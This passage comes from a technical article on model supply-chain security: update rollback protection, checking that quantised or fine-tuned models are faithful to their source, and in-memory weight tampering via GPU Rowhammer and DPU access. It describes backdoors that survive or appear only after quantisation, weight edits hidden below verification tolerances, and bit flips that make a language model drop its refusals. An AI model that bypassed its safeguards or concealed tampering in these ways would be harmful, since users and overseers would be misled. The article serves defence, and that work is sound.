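Every file in the table is genuine. The attacker doesn't need to know how to plant a backdoor, because the company introduced the flaw itself and may have described it in the release notes.

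Software distributors had this problem long before model producers did. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software. All ten were open to freeze attacks, including those that checked signatures. University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* describes signed packages as "essentially trusted forever". One of the ten, Stork, also checked that timestamps only moved forward, which prevented rollback but not freezing. An attacker could easily get into position by running an official mirror, a server that passes on copies of the official files. The researchers applied to five distributors to run one, using false credentials, and all five accepted them.

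### How The Update Framework checks for old files

The best-known remedy grew out of Thandy, an updater for the Tor anonymity software. Mathewson (2009) described Thandy as immune to rollback and able to detect a mirror that had stopped passing on updates. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, generalized the design into The Update Framework (TUF). TUF works with any kind of file, so it could deliver model weights as well as software.

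TUF adds four small signed files, called metadata, each with its own version number and expiry date.

| Metadata file | What it lists | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys allowed to sign each kind of metadata | Up to several years |
| Targets | The hash and size of every approved file | Until the next expected release |
| Snapshot | The current number of every targets file | Slightly longer than the usual gap between changes |
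| Timestamp | The hash and number of the latest snapshot | A day or two |

In the example, targets file 3 lists the files of model version 3. A server looking for an update takes five steps, checking signatures and expiry dates as it goes:

1. It loads the root file it already trusts and fetches any newer ones. Enough holders of both the old and the new root keys must have signed each new root file.
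2. It downloads the timestamp file and rejects it if its number is lower than the last one accepted.
3. It downloads the snapshot, compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file, and checks that no targets file has dropped to a lower number or disappeared.
4. It downloads the targets file and compares its number with the snapshot.
5. It downloads the model and compares the hash of every file with the targets file.

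The rollback fails at step 2, because January's timestamp file has a lower number than one the server has already accepted. In the freeze attack, the attacker can keep sending the last timestamp file from before version 3, but that file expires within a day or two. After that, the server still can't get version 3, but it can report a problem. The old tokenizer fails at step 5, because its hash is not in targets file 3.

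The snapshot matters when different teams sign different parts, such as the weights and the system prompt. It lists the current version number of each team's targets file, so an attacker cannot pair a new file from one team with an old file from another.

A new server has no earlier version numbers to compare with. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017), in *Mercury*, recommend supplying the latest root file and snapshot with the updating software, so that the server can compare against them on its first check.

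Dividing the work between several keys also limits the damage if a thief steals one. Samuel and colleagues worked out what each theft would allow:

| Stolen keys | Malicious files? | Freeze? | Mix-and-match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another metadata file expires | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
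| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because an automated service uses it constantly. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that keeping it separate lets the snapshot key stay offline. Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring signatures from at least two keys for the root and targets files.

### Choosing an expiry date

The Update Framework's *Security* states that trust "should expire if it is not renewed". A short lifetime exposes a freeze attack sooner but causes more false alarms. If the company's timestamp service is down for two days, every server will have an expired file, just as in an attack. TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it. A model server could reasonably keep running its current model, refuse any changes and alert an engineer.

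Kuppusamy and colleagues proposed that administrators sign an extra snapshot with offline keys, for instance every month. Docker and Flynn, two companies that used TUF, left this out, partly because it was extra work and partly because they worried that an administrator would forget to sign and users would suspect an attack.

Expiry dates also depend on an accurate clock. If an attacker can set a server's clock back, an expired file becomes valid again.

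### Withdrawing a key or a model

Sometimes a company cannot wait for a file to expire. In August 2008 an intruder used a signing system at Red Hat, a software company, to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed its key was still safe inside special hardware, but Samuel and colleagues point out that the company had no secure way to tell customers' computers to reject the signed packages. At about the same time, an intruder broke into the signing server of Fedora, a related Linux distribution. Fedora sent out its replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had.

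Under TUF, the holders of the root keys withdraw a stolen key by publishing a new root file without it. To withdraw a model, the company publishes a new targets file without it. This also works when several versions are in use at once, since a targets file can list versions 2 and 3 but not version 1.

Other systems use a revocation list, a signed list of keys or files to reject. An attacker may be able to stop the newest list from arriving, so the list needs an expiry date. Revoking a key to withdraw one bad model also makes servers reject every good model signed with that key.

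The snapshot should keep entries for retired parts. Suppose the company stops using an adapter that had reached version 5 and deletes its entry. If a server then deletes its record of the version number, an attacker who controls the repository could bring back version 2, and the server would accept it. Docker and Flynn keep entries for retired parts for this reason.

### Counters that only go up

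A server can reject old version numbers only if it keeps a record of the highest one it has accepted. According to Docs.rs, a Rust documentation site, a TUF program called Tough stores its latest metadata in an ordinary folder. This is enough to protect against a malicious mirror, but an intruder who can write to the server's disk could delete the folder and set the clock back to January. Version 1 and its original metadata would then pass every check, unless the company had replaced its keys in the meantime.

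Some security chips can keep the record of the latest release off the disk, in a counter that software can raise but never lower. When the server starts, it compares the counter with the release number in the model's signed metadata and refuses to load the model if its number is lower. The server should save and check a new release before it raises the counter. If it raised the counter to 4 and lost power before saving release 4, it would restart with only release 3 and have to reject it. The counter does not help if the intruder can replace the program that reads it.

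Some learned state changes too often for people to sign each version. *MammothDP* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a model inside a protected part of a processor. The system saves the model to disk with its remaining privacy budget, which limits how much more the system may reveal about the training data. In a separate store, it keeps a tag computed from the history of everything it has received. If someone restores an older file, perhaps to recover privacy budget already used, the file's history will not match the tag.

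### What model-signing tools leave out

OpenSSF Model Signing covers a release's files with a single manifest, which prevents an attacker from mixing in files from another release. It does not prevent the use of an old system prompt that the company signed separately. CoSAI's paper on model signing describes no release counter, model expiry date or way to withdraw a single model. Producers can add a release number to the format, but it would help only if verifying programs also recorded the highest number they had accepted.

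Sigstore's short-lived certificates do not fill the gap, because they limit when somebody can sign, not how long the signature stays valid.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested what the missing checks would add. They used knowledge packs, signed collections of documents that an offline AI assistant searches for answers, and offered nine bad packs to a small computer. A verifier that checked only signatures and hashes accepted six of them:

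- an older pack
- a repeat of the current pack
- an expired pack
- a pack built for a different search model
- two packs signed with a revoked key.

A verifier that also checked the release number, expiry date, revocation and compatibility rejected all nine. The extra checks raised the median verification time from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

The researchers designed the fuller verifier with such attacks in mind, so its perfect score shows that the checks work but doesn't establish that they are complete. An early version also made the serious mistake of accepting a signature from any key on file while checking revocation for the key named in the manifest. A thief could therefore sign with the revoked key and name the current one in the manifest. The corrected version uses the same key for both checks.

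Sites that host many models could also use TUF without making users download much metadata. Under TUF's original design, a new user of PyPI, the main public library of Python software, would have had to download about 20 MB of metadata. Kuppusamy and colleagues cut this to 319 kB for some 59,000 projects, mainly by putting version numbers in the snapshot instead of hashes, and TUF adopted their method. The size grows in proportion to the number of projects, so a snapshot with an entry for each of Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files would take roughly 10 MB, which is small compared with a model of several gigabytes.

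### Restoring an old version on purpose

If the company discovers a backdoor in version 3 and wants to return to version 2, its protection against rollback will block the recovery. Its servers have already accepted version 3, so they will reject version 2.

The company could switch off the check for an hour or erase every server's record of past releases. Either would let an attacker install version 1 as well, and an intruder who learned how to do it could repeat it at any time. It is safer to issue the old files again under a new number, which TUF allows because its version numbers belong to the metadata and not to the model:

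1. The company chooses a backup of version 2 and checks its hashes against the original signed manifest.
2. It writes targets file 4, which lists the files of version 2 and leaves out those of version 3.
3. The required number of people sign it.
4. The company issues a new snapshot and timestamp file with higher numbers.
5. The servers accept release 4, because 4 is higher than 3, and install version 2.

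The attacker may have identical files and a genuine signature from March, but that signature covers release number 2, and the attacker cannot sign a higher number. The attacker also cannot bring back the backdoored model, because release 3 is now out of date.

Standards for other devices also allow approved restoration. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran, 2022) lists rising sequence numbers among the security requirements for updating the built-in software of small devices. In a draft of that document, Moran writes that they are meant to stop attackers from "reverting a firmware update against the policies of the relevant authority". Returning to an older version that the authority has approved is therefore acceptable.

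The company may not want to restore everything. It could combine version 2's weights and tokenizer with the stricter system prompt written for version 3. This is also a mixture of old and new files, but people have chosen and approved it. They should test the combination before signing it, because these files have never run together.

Collecting signatures takes time in an emergency. The company could sign release 4 in advance, but anyone who stole the signed release could use it to downgrade the servers. The company could instead keep version 2 on the approved list beside version 3, so an engineer can switch between them without new signatures. An intruder with the engineer's access could also switch them, so the list should include only versions the company would be willing to run.

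Recovery is harder if the intruder has stolen signing keys. In a fast-forward attack, the intruder signs metadata with a huge version number, such as 1,000,000. Servers that accept this metadata then reject the company's release 4 as too old. Kuppusamy and colleagues advise restoring the repository from an offline backup and then replacing the stolen keys. When a server receives a root file with new timestamp or snapshot keys, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and accepts the company's lower version numbers again. Only the holders of the root keys can authorise this reset.

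A hardware counter cannot go back, so the company would have to continue from 1,000,001. If the thief had pushed the counter to its maximum, the company might have to replace the chip. TUF requires each new root file's number to be exactly one higher than the last. A similar rule for hardware counters would stop a thief from using up all the numbers in a single jump.

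## When the model that runs is not the model that was signed

Instead of the files that a model's developer signed, many people run a smaller or adapted version made by somebody else. Its hash differs from the original's even if the work was honest, so customers need evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the version really was made by applying a stated transformation to a stated source. Somebody can check a claim like "a four-bit version of release 3, made with this program and these settings", but "based on release 3" is too vague because almost any file could fit it.

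### Why people change released models

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. At four bits per weight, a 16 GB model with 8 billion weights shrinks to 4 GB plus some overhead. The program that does this divides the weights into blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to a whole multiple of the scale. Here is a block of four weights with a scale of 0.1 (real blocks are larger):

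| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Stored code | 1 | −3 | 7 | 0 |
| Weight the model uses | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples. Merging combines several models, or folds an adapter into its base model. Format conversion rewrites the weights in a different file layout, which changes the file's hash even if every number stays the same. Comparing two hashes doesn't show how much the files differ, so it can't distinguish a legitimate conversion from a malicious replacement.

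Open models commonly pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). This gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

### Why the quantiser's signature is not enough

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai describe quantisation with a short formula:

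Q = T(X; E)

Q is the quantised file and T is the transformation. X is four inputs: the source weights (W), the recipe that sets the precision of each part, an optional calibration file, and the model's non-weight parts, such as the tokenizer and chat template. The calibration file records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, so that the quantising program can round them more carefully. E is the environment, which includes the program's version, how it was compiled, and the type of processor.

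Suppose a company signs a model, W, and a volunteer transforms it into Q and signs the result. Each signature shows who signed the file, but neither shows that Q was made from W. To check that, someone has to repeat the transformation and compare the result with Q, which works only if honest repetitions produce identical bytes.

Most ordinary software can already be rebuilt with identical results. Liu and Tsai cite one release of Debian, a free operating system, in which more than 96 per cent of the packages came out identical when testers rebuilt them under deliberately varied conditions.

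### An audit of 198 popular models

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed everything needed to rebuild it, including the environment. None of the 198 files passed, so what they call the independent verifiability rate was 0.

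Information about the software and hardware environment was missing in every case. Under a lenient rule, the source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the 198. Only 19 model pages named the version of llama.cpp, the program that usually does the quantising, and none gave the compiler, the processor type and the relevant arithmetic setting.

The zero overstates the problem. GGUF has no standard field for the environment, so no publisher could have passed on the file's own records alone. A verifier who guesses the environment correctly can still rebuild some of the files, and a match would be just as convincing as if the environment had been recorded. Liu and Tsai did this for at least three of the 198.

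They tried to rebuild eight files, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of one model from each of four of the repositories. Using only the details on the model pages, they could rebuild one file. Most of the failures occurred because the pages omitted the full recipe or the arithmetic setting. A label such as "Q4_K_M" does not show which parts the publisher kept at higher precision, which is part of the recipe. The results for the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-0.8B show the effect of each omission. Its weights are divided into 335 named arrays, called tensors.

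| Details used | Tensors matched on an Intel-type processor | Tensors matched on an Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Model page only | 260 | 140 |
| Model page and recipe | 335 | 193 |
| Model page, recipe and arithmetic setting | 335 | 335 |

With both details, the weights in seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the Intel-type processor, and five matched on Arm. Two of the Arm failures were harmless because the files differed only in blocks where every weight was zero. The file that failed on both processors came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor it is compiled on. None of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced that file.

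All four repositories belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most, so seven out of eight is not an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole. But the missing details were small. For one model, the recipe alone raised matching files from 0 to all 23.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and source weights, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005 per cent, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file itself, not just the text used to compute it.

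### How a compiler setting changes the weights

A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions for a particular processor. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, rounding once at the end. Others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to work out 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51:

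- With two roundings, 1.5129 becomes 1.51, and the answer is 0.
- With one rounding, the answer is 1.5129 − 1.51, or 0.0029.

Both are acceptable arithmetic. During quantisation, however, the program tries many scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one it keeps. A weight of 0.2505 gets the code 3 with a scale of 0.100, but 2 with a scale of 0.101.

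Liu and Tsai confirmed an earlier report that this happens in llama.cpp. They quantised the same weights with default settings on an Arm computer and an Intel-type computer, and the results differed between the two computers in three of four formats. The fourth, an 8-bit format, does not search for scales in this way. When they told the compiler to keep multiplication and addition separate, all four formats matched.

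The change had almost no effect on quality. In one test of how well the model predicted text, its error score rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within chance variation. The setting was not the default in llama.cpp, and a proposal to make it the default was still awaiting approval in September 2026. Adopting the proposal would be an improvement with little downside, although publishers would still need to record the program's version and the processor type.

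### A signed recipe that others can repeat

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of the inputs as well as the output:

1. The quantiser signs a manifest with the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the hash of the calibration file, the environment and the parts that are not weights.
2. Independent rebuilders repeat the transformation and compare hashes.
3. They publish signed results in a public log.
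4. Users check the log before installing the model, without rebuilding anything themselves.

If honest rebuilds always produce the same output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim. A user still needs a reason to believe that at least one rebuilder is honest and that somebody has examined this particular file. Popular models would probably attract rebuilders first.

The manifest also has to trace the model back to the developer's weights. Volunteers usually convert those weights to a full-precision GGUF file before quantising them, and a rebuild that starts from the converted file does not check the conversion. Liu and Tsai reproduced the conversion exactly for the one model they tried.

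Chat templates need a separate check. The researchers compared only the weights, partly because llama.cpp writes local folder names into the rest of the file. They also took the template from the published file, so a rebuild like theirs would copy a malicious template. Comparing the template with the developer's own would reveal the difference.

### What rebuilding cannot catch

If an attacker has put a backdoor in the source weights, faithful quantisation will reproduce it. Researchers have also built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation, so testing the original would not reveal the problem. Rebuilding the quantised model from the same source would not reveal it either, because the quantisation was not tampered with and the two copies would match.

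Whoever quantises the model normally chooses the calibration file and could pick one that damages the model in a particular way. The manifest records which file they used, which helps an investigator later, but it does not show that the file is harmless.

If a verifier cannot reproduce the environment and instead accepts any file that is close enough, an attacker can hide edits within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Compiler differences changed 0.22 per cent of the weights in its 4-bit version, typically by about one seventieth of the weights' standard deviation. Moving a weight by one code typically changed it about 20 times as much as the compiler differences did. A statistical test could therefore catch random tampering once it affected between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent of the weights, depending on how many environments the verifier had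 to allow for. At the upper end of that range, an attacker could hide about 2 million random edits.

Carefully chosen edits were harder to catch. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" while keeping every change below the test's threshold, though a similar attempt on another sentence failed. A proposed internet standard would record an error tolerance for each layer. An edit like this could pass such a check, but an exact comparison would expose it.

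### Using trusted hardware

Some transformations are impractical to repeat because the source is secret or the results vary between machines. They can instead run inside a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program ran on which data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that quantises a model inside a protected area. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the protected area quantises them and signs a statement containing the hashes of the original and quantised weights. Anyone can then link the two files without seeing either, and quantisation does not have to produce the same bytes each time.

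In exchange, everyone has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. The statement also shows only that an approved program ran, so somebody still has to inspect the program. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the work on hardware from several makers and letting each customer decide which to trust. That strengthens the evidence but exposes a secret model to every device involved, and one broken device could leak it.

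Protected hardware can be slow and short of memory. When the researchers ran safety tests on a quantised model, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. Quantisation happens once per release, so its cost matters less. The researchers say the same preparation step could cover fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than quantisation, and usually many GPUs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that avoids running the whole job in protected hardware. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The cloud provider trains on ordinary GPUs, saves the state at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of that state. Afterwards the customer picks blocks at random, and protected hardware recomputes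 them from the saved state.

On models with 8 and 14 billion weights, this made training 11 to 36 per cent slower. It also needed 131 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 examples, so a job with 100,000 examples would need 6 to 15 terabytes. As with spot checks on a file, tampering confined to a few blocks is hard to catch. If the provider altered only one of 1,000 blocks, checking ten would find it 1 per cent of the time.

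AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences between the GPU and the protected processor. Jin and colleagues consider these differences small enough in training, but when they checked a model's answers in a common 16-bit format, the tolerance they needed left room for an attacker. A 32-bit format reduced the errors by a factor of at least 1,000. There is reason for caution about training too, because numerically small changes, such as the targeted edit described above, can still alter what a model does.

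### Proving the calculation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can show that somebody performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Unlike attestation, it does not require trusting a hardware maker. Many such proofs use sumcheck, a method that lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Large sums make up most of a model's arithmetic.

Take the formula f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy. A prover claims that its values add up to 11 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The verifier checks this in three steps:

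1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they total 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, which gives 23. The prover sends the formula for x = 4, which is 7y + 8. With y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 8 and 15, which total 23.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, which gives 43, and confirms that f(4, 5) is 43.

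A prover who falsely claimed 12 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so a verifier who picks x at random from an enormous range of numbers would almost certainly catch the lie. Each round handles one variable, so a sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds. In a real proof, the prover first publishes a fingerprint of the secret weights so that it can't change them between rounds.

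*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied such proofs to the training of adapters for models with up to 13 billion weights. The proof covers the model's predictions, the gradients and the resulting update. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one training step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours.

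Memory is another obstacle. In a test by Xia and colleagues, one step for a 13-billion-weight model with long inputs needed 45 GB, too much for a 40 GB GPU. Checking a proof took 14 to 31 per cent as long as making one, although checking is supposed to be quick. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic instead of the rounded arithmetic that GPUs normally use. An ordinary training run would not produce exactly the same model, so a developer would have to release the whole-number version.

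A proof of training is more useful if it also identifies the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a dataset whose fingerprint the trainer had published. Xia and colleagues list the proof as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four large GPUs, but they don't give a model size, so the figure is hard to compare with those for the adapter proofs.

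Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training of a large model takes too much computation. They instead prove that a particular checkpoint achieves a stated result on text chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. The proof covers only the test result, so a model with a backdoor could achieve the same result if the auditor's text did not contain the trigger.

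### Checking that no step is missing

A release may involve several transformations, each with its own evidence. Miao, Dai and Li (2026) show in *H-CRSPV* that every piece of evidence provided can be valid while a necessary piece is missing.

Suppose a program merges two adapters into a base model using whole numbers. For one weight, it adds the scaled contributions to get 288, then divides by 10 and rounds to 29. A dishonest publisher could prove that the sum is 288, leave out the proof of the rounding, and store 12 in the released file. A verifier that checks only the proofs it receives would find nothing wrong.

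H-CRSPV, a release check, prevents this by fixing the requirements in advance. A trusted party registers a description of the transformation, and several validators independently use it to work out every statement that needs evidence. The publisher can choose how to prove each statement but cannot leave any out. The validators also check that each piece of evidence belongs to this release, and they block the release until a period for challenges has passed.

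Miao and colleagues made 36 releases with a missing or outdated step. A verifier that checked only the submitted evidence accepted all 36, but H-CRSPV rejected them all and accepted six honest releases. Two simpler methods, using a fixed checklist and repeating the whole transformation, also caught all 36. The checklist took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 for H-CRSPV.

Repeating the work is therefore better for a small merge whose inputs are available. H-CRSPV makes more sense when the inputs are large or hard to obtain. In one test, four validators would have had to download 12.4 GB to repeat the work, but needed only about 10 MB to check the evidence.

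Some of that evidence is weaker than a proof. In the main example, 320 of the 345 required statements relied on a certificate signed by three of four appointed certifiers. The certificate shows that they vouched for the statements, but somebody would have to notice any error and object before the deadline. The system also depends on the registered description being correct, and it supports only whole-number calculations and a restricted adapter format.

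### What fine-tuned models would need

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly than quantisation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number of GPUs, their version or the batch size (how many inputs the model handles together) can significantly change a model's answers through rounding differences. Similar differences can build up during training, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced.

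| Method | What it would need for fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Exact rebuild | The training data in the original order, every random seed, and software and hardware that always give the same result |
| Trusted hardware | Protected memory across many GPUs, or block checks with a very small tolerance |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Much cheaper proofs, and support for training all the weights as well as adapters |
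| H-CRSPV | A registered description of the training, and evidence for every step of it |

A developer can make the problem smaller by publishing the adapter separately. Anyone can then repeat the merge under fixed settings and confirm that the final model contains only the signed base model and that adapter. Only the adapter's training would still need a proof or trusted hardware.

Even a valid proof of training would not show that the training examples were harmless. ProjectDiscovery made its credential-stealing model by ordinary adapter training, so an accurate proof of every step would have been valid. If the proof also identified the dataset, an auditor with access to the data could look for the examples that trained the model to steal credentials.

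## Changes to weights in memory

A server usually checks a model's files when it loads them, then runs the copy in memory for days or weeks. If someone alters that copy, the files on disk still match their signed hashes, so checking them again doesn't detect the change. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU, but even it would miss a change made an hour after that check.

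An attacker can sometimes change weights in memory without administrator access to the server. Researchers have shown that a program sharing the GPU can disturb memory cells until bits change, and that a compromised management device inside the server can overwrite memory. Restarting the server to clear the altered weights also removes much of the evidence.

### What one flipped bit can do

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number. In the common FP16 format, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction:

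value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

A weight of 0.0625 has an exponent of 11, or 01011 in binary, and a fraction of 0. The effect of changing one bit depends on its position:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.06256 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.09375 |
| Sign bit | −0.0625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.03125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 4,096 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.0625 changes the exponent from 11 to 27 and multiplies the weight by 65,536, to 4,096. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 products, with inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.0625 with mixed signs. The sum would typically be around 4 in magnitude, so a single product of about 4,096 would be far larger than the rest of the sum. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight with a magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all of them, so the dangerous flips are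 from 0 to 1.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, charge leaks from nearby rows, and some bits there may flip before the chip refreshes them. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attacker could run ordinary programs on a GPU shared in turns with the victim, as some cloud services allow, and the card's error correction was off. The attack could flip eight bits across the four sections of memory tested.

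They used four of these bits against five image classifiers. Two of the bits fell on the highest exponent bit of a weight, and a single flip cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. The other two fell on fraction bits, and no classifier lost as much as 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The figures for the damaging flips are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but with one of those bits, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy.

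This is sabotage, and users would soon notice it. Subverting a model takes more control, because the attacker needs to flip particular bits and the chip's weak cells may not hold those bits. However, Coalson and colleagues report that flipping 25 or fewer chosen bits can make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Three attacks published in 2026 gave the attacker much more control by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory. A corrupted entry can give a program access to memory that belongs to others. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which took over the whole host computer. Both work only when the IOMMU is off, as it is by default on many machines. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.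 *GPUBreach* (2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory no longer depends on which bits happen to flip and could make an edit as precise as Lazarus.

The most powerful version so far comes from Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, who compared the number of flips each attack produced on the A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Main effect shown |
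|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with error correction on |

The A5000, a related card, had even more flips, at 377,552 per gigabyte. But GPUThor produced no flips on the newer cards or the HBM cards it was tested on. HBM is the stacked memory in the data-centre GPUs that run most large models, and GPUHammer had also failed on an A100, which uses it. HBM's on-chip error correction could hide single flips, so these results don't prove that HBM is immune. For now, the demonstrated danger is mainly to people who run models on workstation cards, including cards rented in the cloud.

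### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed CNN an attack that does not rely on faulty memory cells. According to CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely altered the weights of a model running on an NVIDIA platform so that it assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

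The attacker generally needs network access to one of two small computers inside the server, either the data processing unit (DPU), which handles networking and storage, or the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory from the DPU. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

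NVIDIA replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. NVIDIA is probably right, but the attack still matters. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt the results and agreed that the attack works like any other that uses direct memory access, the feature that lets devices use memory without going through the processor. Eclypsium also says that the protections exist, but that they depend on how operators configure them.

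The access it requires is also realistic. Security researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in management controllers in summer 2026. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrates a way around the startup checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, followed by an attack on the host's memory. CNN's account omits success rates and the number of weights the researchers changed, so the demonstration it describes is hard to compare with published weight edits.

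### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA issued an advisory after GPUHammer, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025). The advisory mainly recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data.

A seven-bit example shows how it works. Four of the bits hold data, and the other three make the number of 1s even in each of these groups:

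- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The word 0110011 passes all three checks. If position 6 flips, groups 2 and 4 fail. Adding their numbers gives 6, the position of the bit that the hardware must flip back.

One more check bit, covering the whole word, distinguishes one flip from two, so the hardware reports a double error without trying to repair it. However, three flips can look like one. If positions 3, 5 and 7 all flip, only group 1 fails, and the hardware flips position 1 as if it were the only error. The system then records a successful repair even though the word has four wrong bits.

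Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 protects each 16 bytes of data in roughly this way. When they ran GPUThor with ECC on, they caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four sections of memory. A double error crashes the GPU, and they could cause about one an hour. They estimate that this rate would mean five and a half hours of downtime a day in a cloud service.

The errors also let the team take over the host. The triple error caused no crash, so they could exploit it without a time limit, even with the IOMMU on. After a double error, the corrupted data stayed usable for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped everything, which was long enough for the attack if the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA in April 2026.

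ECC is still worth having. It stopped all the earlier GPU attacks, and GPUHammer reports that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took up about 6.5 per cent of memory. But not everyone can turn it on. Three of the four cards used in GPUThor were rented from a cloud provider that gave customers no such option. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the A6000's counter largely stops after a few thousand.

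ECC does not protect against an attacker who writes to memory in the normal way, as Eclypsium did, because the hardware computes new check bits for the new data.

### Hashing the weights again

A server can hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and compare the result with a trusted hash. This detects any change present during the check, whether from a flipped bit or a deliberate write. Loading software often rearranges or converts the weights, so the operator needs to record the trusted hash from a freshly verified copy in the same layout.

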